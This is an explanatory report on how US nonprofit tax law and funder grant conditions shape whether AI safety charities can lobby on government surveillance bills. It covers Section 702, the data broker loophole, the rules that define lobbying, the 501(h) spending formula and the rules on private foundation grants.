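# How funders and nonprofit law limit what AI safety groups can say about surveillance

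## The groups, their funders and the surveillance questions at issue

Frontier-risk groups are nonprofits whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems. They test models for dangerous abilities, study how people can keep control of AI, and propose laws. Many are US charities, and they depend on a few large donors. Their founders worried mostly about future AI systems, but government surveillance now overlaps with their subject because agencies use AI to search the personal data they intercept and buy.

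Tax law lets a charity founded to prevent an AI catastrophe publicly oppose a surveillance bill. The charity can publish its opposition and spend some money asking legislators to vote no. The law limits how much it can lobby, but only some ways of opposing a bill count as lobbying. Even when the law allows the work, the charity may lack the money for it or decide against it.

At least one AI policy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has taken a side on surveillance law. Its paper *Security Without a Blank Check* (August 2026) endorsed the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill that would make agencies get a warrant before searching Americans' messages in a large intelligence database. The paper called the bill urgent mainly because AI software can now analyse those messages and few rules govern that use.

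### Legal forms and kinds of lobbying

In US tax law, a charity is an organisation that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It is exempt from income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report written for Congress (Chung, 2024).

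A 501(c)(3) charity is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity draws money from a variety of sources and may lobby within limits. A private foundation usually gets its money from one donor or family, and it generally pays a tax on whatever it spends on lobbying. Chung explains that the law presumes a 501(c)(3) is a private foundation unless it can show public support or public activity. A frontier-risk group that depends on one donor can therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to look for others.

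A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare group, can lobby without a cap. Lobbying on matters germane to its programmes may even be its only activity, according to the IRS, the US tax agency. It may also do some campaign work, as long as this is not its main activity. However, its donors get no charitable deduction.

The Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by charities in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. It reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise the group's lobbying and had not stopped the group from speaking. The limit applies whatever the topic, so lobbying on a wiretap bill uses up a charity's allowance in the same way as lobbying on a bill about testing AI models.

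For at least some charities, the legal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines two kinds. Direct lobbying means giving legislators or their staff a view on specific legislation. It also covers giving that view to other officials who help shape the legislation, if the main purpose is to influence it. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public a view on specific legislation and encouraging people to act on the legislation. The encouragement can be a request to call a senator, a legislator's phone number, a petition, or just the names of members who oppose the group's view or are undecided.

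H.R. 8035 was introduced in 2026 to extend the government's main warrantless surveillance power without changes. A charity's policy analyst who emails a Senate aide to argue against the bill is lobbying directly. A newsletter that attacks the bill and asks readers to call their senators is grassroots lobbying. If the newsletter attacks the bill but doesn't ask readers to act, it is generally neither kind of lobbying. In one example on the eCFR, a mailing endorses two pending bills and opposes another without urging readers to act, and the Treasury does not treat it as grassroots lobbying.

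These definitions apply to charities that have made the 501(h) election, which means choosing to have their lobbying measured by a spending formula. For other charities, the IRS and the courts apply a vaguer test, considering all the circumstances to decide whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of what the charity does. Chung cites a court decision under that test that treated articles as lobbying even though they named no specific legislation. Chung also quotes a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had made the election. The director of a charity that hasn't made it has more reason to be cautious than the Treasury's examples suggest.

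### Where the money comes from

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion across all causes, according to an interview with Tuna in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs. In 2025 Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from other donors.

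Tuna describes three strands of the funder's AI safety work: finding out what the most capable systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards against worst-case risks, and training people for the field. None explicitly includes surveillance, but "policy safeguards" could cover some work on it, and a summary in an interview is weak evidence of what a grantmaker would refuse to fund.

Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Future of Life Institute, which makes grants and also campaigns on AI, got most of its wealth from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network.

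Privacy groups can be funded very differently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation that has fought surveillance cases for decades, relies mainly on money from more than 30,000 dues-paying members. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a congressional subcommittee that over 80 percent of that money comes in donations under $10,000, and that corporate sponsors supply less than 5 percent of EFF's funding. EFF would lose little if one member stopped giving over its position on a bill. A frontier-risk group with three or four funders is more exposed to losing one, whether or not any of them has ever objected.

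### Section 702 and the data broker loophole

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act permitted the US government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant. Ordinarily, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe that a surveillance target is a foreign power or its agent. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 to remove that requirement for foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court instead approves general procedures for up to a year at a time. Under those procedures, the agencies pick their own targets and direct phone, email and internet companies to help.

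When Americans write to a target, agencies collect those messages too. Agencies can then search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant, and most of the political dispute is about these searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, cites official figures showing 349,823 targets in 2025. It also shows that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. A federal district court held in 2025 that such searches need a warrant, but the surveillance court has taken a different view.

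The statute lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Collection continued because the law lets existing court approvals run until they expire. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the current approval dates from March 2026 and runs until 17 March 2027. In November, Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants the law renewed before the new Congress sits because he expects the new Congress to pass a very different version.

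EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose the use of the defence bill. If a frontier-risk charity had signed, that would have been direct lobbying, because the letter expressed a view on specific legislation to legislators. Signing would have taken a few hours of staff time, which adds almost nothing to the lobbying total of a charity that has made the 501(h) election and so counts its lobbying in dollars.

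The same letter asked Congress to close the data broker loophole, which lets the government buy personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read. Brokers compile these records into profiles and sell them to customers that include government agencies. The best documented account is the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which two civil liberties organisations, the ACLU and CDT, filed in court in March 2026. It cites a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged having bought location data from smartphones in the United States for two and a half years. The agency's staff need only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and see where else one of them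 has been.

No federal statute forbids these purchases. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned them, but the bill did not become law. For a group that works on AI, the loophole may matter more than Section 702, because it covers people who have never written to anyone abroad and has no expiry date to force a debate.

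### What AI adds

Both kinds of data existed before modern AI, but the labour of reading them gave people some protection. As Guariglia told the subcommittee, many safeguards depended in practice on how much work it took to follow any one person. AI reduces that work. It can combine records in different formats, such as location trails, browsing logs and social media posts, and draw inferences from the combination. For example, visits to a mosque's website, replies to its posts and a phone near the building during prayers together suggest a person's religion. AI can do this for very many people at once.

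The ACLU and CDT give the example of an agency that buys location data for thousands of phones, with no names or numbers attached. A person could work out who owns a phone by checking where it is at night and during working hours, but would have to repeat this for every phone. AI can match phones to names far faster, then add whatever else the agency holds on each owner. It can go through datasets in moments that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months.

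The filing supports one side in a lawsuit that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, brought against the Department of War over the department's response to the company's limits on surveillance uses. The filing's evidence is uneven. The evidence of purchases comes largely from the agencies' own letters and memos. The claims about AI are partly about what the tools could do, with a smaller number of documented uses. One is a border agency program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop. The small number of documented uses offers little reassurance, because much of the use is secret. The official counts of FBI searches are also limited. They record how often someone looked for an American in the Section 702 data, but they don't cover purchased data or how much software can extract from each result.

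### Law, money and choice

When a frontier-risk group says nothing about a surveillance bill, outsiders usually can't tell why. Three limits could explain the silence, and identifying each one takes different evidence.

The law forbids a charity to back candidates or to make lobbying a substantial part of its work. These rules are published and apply to every public charity, so a group that blames them for its silence on surveillance should be able to name the rule it would break by speaking. If a similar charity lobbies on Section 702 without trouble, the tax code probably doesn't explain the group's silence.

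Funding also limits what a group can say, in ways that are harder to see from outside. A group may spend a general-support grant on any of its lawful work, including an article against a surveillance bill. Other grants pay for a named project. An earmarked grant comes with the understanding that it will pay for a particular activity, such as lobbying, and the donor's legal form affects whether that is allowed. Some gifts arrive through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder takes the tax deduction first and recommends grants later. A group whose grants all pay for tests of AI models may be free to write about data brokers but have no funding to pay staff to do it.

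The remaining explanation is that a group chooses to stay out, and it can have respectable reasons. EFF and its allies already know the subject well. The legislators who want to restore Section 702 may be the ones whose votes an AI safety bill needs. Some staff may also think the power is worth keeping. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, as Michigan Public (2026) reported when the law lapsed, and people who worry about catastrophes have some reason to value foreign intelligence. Choice is also the hardest of the three explanations to separate from money. If a director never proposes the work because they expect a funder to object, no rejected application will exist to show it.

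## Deciding what counts as lobbying and how much a charity may do

A charity director who wants to act on a surveillance bill needs to know whether the planned activity is lobbying and, if so, how much of the year's allowance it will use. For charities that have made the 501(h) election, the rules allow more than many directors assume. Publishing research, filing court briefs and writing to agencies mostly don't count as lobbying, and a charity that spends $5 million a year can spend $400,000 of it on activities that do.

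### Four questions that define lobbying

The Treasury regulation on the eCFR gives electing charities a test that they can work through as four questions.

The first question is whether the communication refers to specific legislation. Legislation means the introduction, amendment, passage, defeat or repeal of bills, resolutions and similar items by Congress, a state legislature or a local council. Courts and agencies are not legislative bodies. A bill before Congress is specific legislation, and so is a specific proposal that no legislator has introduced yet, if the charity supports or opposes it. In one Treasury example, a newsletter reports that another state has passed a certain bill and urges readers to ask their own legislators for the same. The newsletter refers to specific legislation even though no such bill exists in the readers' state.

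Lobbying covers more than attempts to influence bills. The Treasury counts as lobbying a mailing that asks people to write to senators about a cabinet nominee. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins to negotiate it. A group that writes to senators against a nominee for attorney general, or in favour of an AI treaty already under negotiation, therefore uses the same lobbying allowance as it would for a letter on Section 702.

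The next question is whether the communication expresses a view on the legislation, which takes very little. In another of the Treasury's examples, an article expresses a view by calling a pesticide very dangerous and remarking that a bill to ban it will "fortunately" pass. An impartial summary of a bill and the debate about it expresses no view.

Then the charity should ask who will receive the communication. Sending legislators or their staff a view on a bill is direct lobbying even if the charity doesn't ask for a vote. An editorial in a charity's newsletter is not direct lobbying if a senator receives it only as a subscriber. If the senator's aide writes to ask for more information and the charity replies with its opinion of the bill, the reply is generally direct lobbying. Testimony that a charity offers to a committee on its own initiative is also direct lobbying, and newspaper coverage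 doesn't turn it into grassroots lobbying.

The last question, whether the communication encourages people to act, matters only when the audience is the public. Naming a legislator who opposes the charity's view counts as encouragement, and the Treasury applies this rule strictly. An advertisement that identifies "the junior Senator" from a particular state as a supporter of a bill the charity opposes is grassroots lobbying, but one that complains about most of the senators from farm states is not, because it doesn't identify any particular senator. A charity may name a bill's main sponsor if it does so only to identify the bill.

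A stricter rule applies to paid advertising on television, radio and billboards and in general newspapers and magazines during the two weeks before a legislature or a full committee votes on a highly publicised bill. If an advertisement in that period mentions the bill and expresses a view on its general subject, the Treasury presumes that it is grassroots lobbying, even without a call to action. This presumption could apply to a charity that bought newspaper space to criticise Section 702 just before a vote on the defence bill, if enough of the public knew about the vote. The charity could rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements regardless of what Congress is doing.

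### Exceptions and the ban on backing candidates

Some communications meet the definition of lobbying but still don't count as lobbying. For research groups, the most useful exception is for nonpartisan analysis. Despite the name, the analysis may reach a firm conclusion and even endorse a bill, but it must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion.

The Treasury illustrates the exception with a study of a pesticide. The study presents the pesticide's advantages as well as its harms, concludes that it is extremely harmful, and calls a pending Senate bill a much needed remedy. It is exempt even though it names undecided senators on the committee, but it would lose the exemption if it also told readers to write to those senators. A fact sheet that argues for several bills and leaves out the contrary experiments doesn't qualify. To qualify, the charity also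 can't limit distribution to people interested only in one side of the issue.

Another exception covers technical advice that a legislative body requests in writing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), the request has to come in the name of the body, a committee or a subcommittee, and the answer has to be available to all its members. A phone call from a senator's staff or a letter from one senator is not enough. The answer can contain opinions if the committee asked for them or if they relate directly to the information it requested.

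A frontier-risk charity that tests AI models could use this exception. If the House Judiciary Committee asked it in writing how easily current models can match anonymous location data to names, and whether a pending bill would prevent this, the charity could answer both questions without using any of its lobbying allowance. If a charity expects to give such advice often, it should ask the committee's staff for a formal letter.

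The self-defence exception is much less helpful for surveillance work. Bolder Advocacy's *The Self-Defense Exception to Lobbying* (2026) explains that it covers communications with legislators about measures that might affect the charity's own existence, powers or duties, tax exemption, or the deductibility of gifts to it. Grassroots lobbying never qualifies. Asking for a state budget that funds the charity's programmes doesn't qualify either, because the budget affects only what the charity might do in future. A bill to renew Section 702 would fall outside the exception for the same reason, even if the charity's staff feared that agencies would read their messages. If legislators added a clause letting officials revoke charities' tax exemptions, a charity could contest that clause under the exception, but not the rest of the bill.

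None of these exceptions loosens the ban on backing candidates, which allows no amount of campaigning. *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (Manny, 2012) quotes the statute, which bars charities from publishing or distributing statements for or against a candidate. The rules for private foundations also count paying campaign workers as campaigning, along with running a voter registration drive only in the area of the campaign. A charity can urge Congress to let Section 702 expire, but it can't urge voters to remove a senator who wants to keep it. Even without such a request, naming that senator in a newsletter shortly before an election is risky because the newsletter may look like campaign material. The ban applies to elected office, so opposing a cabinet nominee is lobbying, not campaigning.

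### Six ways to act on surveillance

A charity concerned about AI and surveillance can publish a report, file a court brief, comment on an agency's rules or write to Congress. Of these, only a letter to Congress about a named bill is clearly lobbying.

A research report on how agencies use AI to search personal data is not lobbying if it discusses no specific legislation. A report that recommends a bill can still be exempt as nonpartisan analysis. The main risk arises when the charity's campaigners later want to use the report. In one of the Treasury's examples, an organisation spends $5,000 on a balanced report, leaves copies at its office, and then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The whole cost then counts as grassroots lobbying. If the organisation had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, on the scale usual for such reports,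 only the cost of the letter, copying and mailing would have counted.

A charity with a $5 million budget that paid staff $150,000 to write a report would exceed its grassroots lobbying allowance for the year if that spending counted as grassroots lobbying. It can avoid this by distributing the report widely before attaching any call to action, or by waiting to attach one, because costs it paid six months or more before the first call to action don't count.

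A court brief is not lobbying, because a court is not a legislative body. This should hold even when the brief asks judges to rule that a surveillance statute violates the Constitution. A charity can therefore file a brief like the one the ACLU and CDT filed about purchased data in March 2026 without using any of its lobbying allowance.

A comment to an agency about its rules is not lobbying either. In an example from the Treasury, a state passes a law on licensing day care providers, and a week later an organisation sends the responsible agency detailed proposed rules. This does not count as lobbying. A charity could likewise send an intelligence agency draft rules on using AI to analyse purchased data. But writing to an official who is helping to draft a bill does count if the main purpose is to influence the bill.

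A separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, defines lobbying differently from tax law, and directors sometimes confuse the two. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, a guide from the law firm Venable, explains that a charity may have to register under the act if an employee spends more than 20 percent of their time on lobbying activities. The act covers contacts with senior executive officials about rules and programmes as well as bills. A private meeting with White House staff about an agency's surveillance software can therefore count as lobbying under the act but not for tax purposes. Testimony to a congressional committee can be lobbying for tax purposes even though it isn't under the act. The act also exempts written comments submitted in response to a notice in the Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed rules.

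A letter asking Congress to investigate is harder to classify because the Treasury gives no example of one, but it fairly clearly isn't lobbying. Legislation is limited to action on bills, resolutions and similar items, which doesn't include holding a hearing or demanding documents from an agency. In the closest example, a charity president asks a congresswoman to write to an agency about its proposed regulations, and the Treasury doesn't treat that as direct lobbying. A charity could ask the intelligence committees to find out which AI tools agencies use on Section 702 data. It should leave out any opinion on whether to renew the law, and it should not ask for a resolution to set up a special committee, since a resolution is legislation.

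A letter asking for new law without naming a bill may or may not count as lobbying, depending on how specific the request is. The Treasury gives examples of both. A pamphlet that asks people to send their legislators a coupon supporting "a drug-free America" is not lobbying, because the phrase doesn't identify any of the many pending drug bills. A pamphlet that asks readers to support the "President's plan for a drug-free America" is lobbying, because people widely use that phrase for a particular bill before Congress, even though no bill has that name.

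A letter that asks Congress to "protect Americans from AI-enabled surveillance" resembles the coupon. A letter that asks Congress to require a warrant before any agency buys location data is probably lobbying, because it describes a rule precisely enough to be a specific proposal. "Close the data broker loophole" is somewhere between the two, and may become lobbying once legislators and journalists use the phrase for one pending bill. A charity that is unsure can count the letter as lobbying. With the election in place, this uses little of the charity's lobbying limit, and it is safer than weakening the letter until it no longer asks for anything.

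A letter to legislators opposing H.R. 8035, the bill to extend Section 702, is direct lobbying. A page or two of one-sided argument doesn't qualify for the nonpartisan analysis exception, which requires a full and fair exposition.

These answers are less certain for a charity that hasn't made the election. The definition of lobbying that applies to it includes publishing documents that advocate specific legislative action, according to Political Law Briefing, so a report that ends by recommending a bill could count. Even the self-defence exception may not cover these charities. The IRS has issued no binding guidance on this, although Bolder Advocacy cites two internal IRS memoranda from the 1970s that suggest the exception applies.

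### The spending formula

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out how much an electing charity may spend. The calculation starts from its exempt-purpose expenditures, which are roughly what it spends on its mission in a year. The charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, until the total allowance reaches $1 million

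The first three bands together allow $225,000. A charity that spends $2 million a year adds 5 percent of the remaining $500,000, or $25,000, so it may spend $250,000 on lobbying. At $5 million, it adds 5 percent of $3.5 million, or $175,000, so it may spend $400,000. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches at a budget of $17 million.

No more than a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying. The charity can spend all of it on direct lobbying.

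| Yearly exempt-purpose spending | Total allowance | Most it can spend on grassroots lobbying | Allowance as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $250,000 | $62,500 | 12.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $20 million | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 5% |

Charities have to count the full cost of lobbying. Tax Notes' *Records of lobbying and grass roots expenditures* lists payments to outside lobbyists, printing and mailing, and part of employees' pay. Research, preparation and a share of overheads count too. If a newsletter contains a call to action, counting only the cost of the sentence that makes the request is unreasonable under the allocation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations.

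Even so, signing a coalition letter uses little of the allowance. If a charity's staff take ten hours to read, discuss and sign a letter against H.R. 8035, at $100 an hour including overheads, the letter costs $1,000. That is 0.25 percent of the $400,000 that a charity with a $5 million budget may spend on lobbying each year. A full-time lobbyist costing $200,000 a year with overheads would use half of the allowance.

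The split between direct and grassroots lobbying gives groups with real members an advantage. Political Law Briefing explains that a charity is lobbying directly when it urges its own members to contact legislators. A group can therefore ask 20,000 members to call Congress without drawing on its smaller grassroots allowance, but it would have to use that allowance to ask 20,000 newsletter subscribers who aren't members.

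A charity makes the election by filing a one-page form, Form 5768. It can file at any time during the tax year in which it wants the formula to apply, and the election continues until the charity revokes it. A charity whose tax year ends in December could sign a letter in November, file the form in December, and have the formula apply to the letter. Churches and private foundations can't make the election.

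### What happens to a charity that lobbies too much

An electing charity that exceeds its allowance in one year pays a tax of 25 percent on the excess. If the charity with the $5 million budget spent $480,000 on lobbying, it would be $80,000 over and would owe $20,000. When a charity exceeds both its total and its grassroots limits, it pays tax only on the larger excess.

A charity can overspend in one year and keep its exemption, because the test normally combines four years of spending. It loses the exemption if its total lobbying over that period exceeds 150 percent of its total allowances, or if its grassroots lobbying exceeds 150 percent of its grassroots allowances.

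A Treasury regulation reproduced by FindLaw gives two examples with different outcomes. In one, Organisation X spent more than its lobbying allowance in three years out of four and paid $16,250 in tax. It kept its exemption because it spent $420,000 on lobbying over the four years, which was less than $532,500, or 150 percent of its total allowances of $355,000.

Organisation W was well within its overall limit, having spent $470,000 on lobbying over four years against allowances of $580,000. But $220,000 of the spending went to grassroots work, for which its allowances were only $145,000. The ceiling was 150 percent of the grassroots allowances, or $217,500. Because W exceeded that ceiling by $2,500, it lost its exemption for the following year and would have to apply to the IRS to regain it. For a group that plans a public campaign against a surveillance bill, the grassroots limit is the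 more important one to monitor.

Unpaid volunteers can do a lot of lobbying without using any of an electing charity's allowance, because only spending counts toward it. The cost of recruiting and training them does count, and the Treasury treats it as grassroots spending if the volunteers will collect signatures for a petition to legislators.

Under the default test, which is harsher, the IRS considers the hours that paid staff and volunteers spend on lobbying as well as the money. A charity can lose its exemption for excessive lobbying in a single year. It then owes a tax of 5 percent of that year's lobbying expenditures, and managers who agreed to the spending can owe another 5 percent if they knew that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result.

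Nobody can say in advance how much lobbying is too much under this test. Manny, a law professor at New York University, writes that even the IRS doesn't know when lobbying becomes "substantial". In 1955 a federal appeals court held that less than 5 percent of an organisation's time and effort was not substantial. Later courts moved away from percentages and weighed lobbying against the organisation's aims and circumstances. According to a Treasury document in Tax Notes, Congress created the election in 1976 because it was concerned about the default test.

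A very large charity may still have a reason to stay with the default test. At a budget of $100 million, the formula limits lobbying to 1 percent of spending, and a court might accept more under the default test. At $5 million, the formula allows 8 percent and its rules define exactly what counts as lobbying, so a charity that size gives up little by electing it.

Some directors fear that filing the form will attract an audit. Berry (2020), a political scientist at Tufts University, reports in *Expanding Nonprofit Advocacy* that the IRS audits charities that file it no more often than other charities. Berry adds that the agency rarely punishes charities for breaking the lobbying and campaign rules, although an investigation alone can frighten others. According to an article published by ICNL, a nonprofit law centre, enforcement is selective and the IRS may open a review after a rival organisation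 complains. A group that takes on a contentious issue like surveillance should therefore keep good records even if it lobbies very little.

Tax receipts also suggest that penalties for lobbying are rare. IRS data for 2024 group these penalties with other excise taxes. Two unrelated taxes, on high executive pay and on the investment income of private colleges and universities, made up 97 percent of what organisations owed in that group. Penalties for excess lobbying are part of the other 3 percent. The data can't show whether their share is small because charities obey the rules or because the IRS seldom checks.

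### How well charities know the rules

Many charity leaders believe the law is stricter than it is. The best known evidence comes from a survey done around the year 2000, which Berry and Arons used in their book *A Voice for Nonprofits* (2003). It collected data from 1,738 U.S. nonprofits. The researchers gave the leaders eight statements about what a charity may legally do. Barely half knew that a charity may support or oppose federal legislation, and on two of the statements the leaders did worse than chance. One executive told the researchers in an interview that charities were not allowed to influence public policy at all.

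Berry estimates that about 2.5 percent of charities have made the election. Those that had did markedly more advocacy than the rest, which Berry interprets as evidence that clear rules encourage charities to speak. That is plausible, but charities that already plan to lobby have the most reason to file the form, so part of the difference probably existed before they filed.

*The Retreat of Influence* (Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe, 2023), a report for the nonprofit coalition Independent Sector, found in a newer survey that only 32 percent of charities knew in 2022 that they could support or oppose federal legislation. The report gives 54 percent for 2000, but *Nonprofits may engage in advocacy and limited lobbying, but few do so* (Faulk, MacIndoe and Kim, 2023), an article about the same research, gives 73 percent. Berry's "barely half" is closer to the 54 percent figure.

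Only 25 percent of the roughly 2,300 executive directors surveyed said that their organisation had ever lobbied, compared with 74 percent in 2000. Only 31 percent reported any advocacy or lobbying in the previous five years. The apparent drop is uncertain, because the researchers have since qualified it. The Schar School's *New Report Reveals More Measured Approach to Political Advocacy Among Nonprofits* (2024) describes later research by the same team, which found that what had changed was how nonprofits define "political advocacy". Another part of the 2023 report found that the percentage of charities that lobby was stable. Many directors may now use another name for activities that their predecessors called lobbying.

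Ignorance of the law is only one reason why charities stay out of politics. Faulk and colleagues found that 56 percent of charities that did no policy work considered it irrelevant to their mission. *Earning Influence* (Rogers and Miller, 2025) summarises follow-up interviews with nonprofit leaders, which found that the main barriers were a lack of resources and capacity, and that poor understanding of the rules was another. Of the charities in coalitions, 57 percent advocated or lobbied, compared with 12 percent of the others. Coalition members can share the work of following a bill and drafting a letter, but charities that want to lobby are also more likely to join a coalition.

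These surveys cover food banks, theatres and day care centres as well as policy groups. Berry found that large institutions such as universities and hospitals tended to understand the law, while small and mid-sized charities often didn't. A frontier-risk group with lawyers and policy staff probably knows that it may lobby, even if its budget is modest. A small research group without them could easily make the same mistake as the executives in the interviews.

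Charities that lobby usually spend little on it. Philanthropy Journal's *Investment needed in nonprofit policy work* (2008) reports a Johns Hopkins survey of nonprofits that did any lobbying or advocacy. Fewer than 15 percent of them spent even 2 percent of their budgets on that work. For a charity that spends $5 million a year, 2 percent would be $100,000, a quarter of what the formula allows.

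## Checking what a grant may pay for

A charity can be far below its lobbying limit and still have no money it may spend on lobbying, because the limit applies to the charity as a whole and the conditions on its money vary from grant to grant. A director who wants staff to work on a Section 702 letter has to check who funds their salaries and what conditions come with the money.

Private foundations face the strictest rules, but they can still support a charity that lobbies, and the charity can sometimes use the foundation's money to lobby. Many grant agreements forbid that use even when the law allows it.

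### The tax on a foundation's lobbying

Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, imposes a 20 percent tax on any amount a private foundation pays to influence legislation. A manager who agreed to the payment knowing it was taxable can owe another 5 percent, up to $10,000 for each expenditure, according to the IRS. The foundation must also try to recover the money. If it doesn't correct the mistake in time, it owes a further tax equal to the full amount. Unlike an electing charity, a foundation has no tax-free allowance for lobbying.

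The IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990) made the definition of lobbying almost the same for foundations as for charities that have made the 501(h) election. A foundation can therefore pay for a court brief against Section 702, comments on an agency's rules or a balanced study of how agencies use purchased location data, even if the grant is solely for that work. Much of what a frontier-risk group might do about surveillance needs no special arrangement with its funders.

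A foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an oral agreement about how the charity will use the money is enough to earmark it. If a foundation's programme officer and a charity's director agree by phone that a grant will pay for a lobbyist to fight H.R. 8035, the foundation has earmarked the grant, whatever the award letter contains. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foundation directs a charity to hire a particular person to spend $20,000 of a grant on lobbying, and the foundation owes tax on that amount.

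### General-support grants

General-support grants leave the charity the most freedom. A foundation owes no tax on such a grant even if the charity later uses the money to lobby, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. This is true even if the foundation knows in advance that the charity lobbies. In another Treasury example, a charity that spends more than $7 million a year tells a foundation that it has made the 501(h) election and expects to lobby. The foundation gives it $200,000 for general support and owes no tax on the grant.

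The foundation is usually safe even if the charity later loses its tax exemption for lobbying too much, as long as the foundation does not control the charity and did not know about the change in its status when making the grant. Any grant money the charity spends on lobbying still counts towards the charity's own lobbying limit.

Alliance for Justice's factsheet *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) explains that general support grants can't go to one programme within a larger charity or to a project that another charity hosts. An AI policy team inside a university therefore has to rely on project grants, which are subject to a different rule.

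### A $500,000 surveillance project

The IRS's *Specific project grants* sets two conditions under which a private foundation can fund a charity's project that includes lobbying. The foundation must not earmark the grant for lobbying, and its total grants for the project in any year must not exceed the charity's budget for the project's non-lobbying activities.

Suppose a charity plans a one-year project on AI and government surveillance, with this budget:

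- $250,000 for research on how agencies use AI to search purchased data
- $150,000 for court briefs and comments on agency rules
- $100,000 for lobbying Congress to require a warrant

The non-lobbying budget is $400,000, so a private foundation can safely give up to that amount. If it gave the full $500,000, the extra $100,000 would be a taxable expenditure and the foundation would owe $20,000 in tax. A manager who knowingly approved the grant could owe another $5,000.

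The charity can raise the remaining $100,000 from individual donors or membership dues, or take it from general-support money it already has. It can also ask another private foundation, because the cap applies to each foundation separately. The IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter answering a charity's questions that a foundation need not worry if the charity is seeking the rest of the budget from other foundations. One foundation could therefore give $400,000 and another $100,000. Together they would fund the whole project, including the lobbying, and neither would owe tax as long as neither earmarked its grant for the lobbying.

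A single private foundation can't fund the whole project this way, which makes the rule awkward for frontier-risk groups that depend on one donor. If all of a group's money comes from one foundation's project grants, it has nothing left to pay for the $100,000 of lobbying. The foundation could also give the group general support, but the two aren't allowed to agree that this money will pay for the lobbying.

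The charity doesn't have to keep the foundation's money separate from the money it spends on lobbying unless the grant agreement requires it. The foundation can rely on a budget signed by an officer of the charity unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In a Treasury example, a foundation pays a university to study pesticides, and the university's budget contains no lobbying. The foundation owes no tax even though the university later uses some of the grant to send someone to testify on a pesticide bill.

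A charity that repeatedly underestimates its lobbying can leave its funder owing tax. If the surveillance bill moved faster than expected and the charity spent $180,000 on lobbying instead of $100,000, the foundation would still owe no tax for that year. But suppose the foundation knew about the overspending and paid another $400,000 for a second year on the same budget, and the charity again spent $180,000 on lobbying. Only $320,000 of the project's second-year spending would have gone to other work, so the foundation would owe tax on the remaining $80,000 of its grant. The Treasury applies the same reasoning to an example with smaller amounts.

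Multi-year grants allow some flexibility, which suits surveillance work because lobbying tends to peak when a law is about to expire. The Treasury gives the example of a three-year project that costs $200,000 a year, with lobbying budgets of $10,000, $20,000 and $100,000. A foundation pays $200,000 in the first year and $50,000 in each of the next two. The first payment is more than that year's non-lobbying budget of $190,000, but the foundation may count its $300,000 total as three yearly payments of $100,000, none of which exceeds that year's non-lobbying budget.

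### Clauses that forbid more than the law does

Many funders ban lobbying in every grant that isn't for general support, to avoid any suggestion that they earmarked the money for it, according to an Alliance for Justice factsheet. The group calls such bans overly restrictive and notes that they cancel the benefit of the project rule. The IRS explained in a 2004 letter that a foundation needs a specific ban only if the recipient isn't a public charity. The letter is general information, not a binding ruling, but it matches the regulation, which allows project grants without such a clause.

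A foundation can protect itself and still leave the charity free to lobby by stating that no oral or written agreement directs the grant to lobbying. The IRS accepts this statement unless there is evidence to the contrary. A similar-looking clause, which says that no part of the grant may go to lobbying, bars the charity by contract from using the grant for something that tax law allows.

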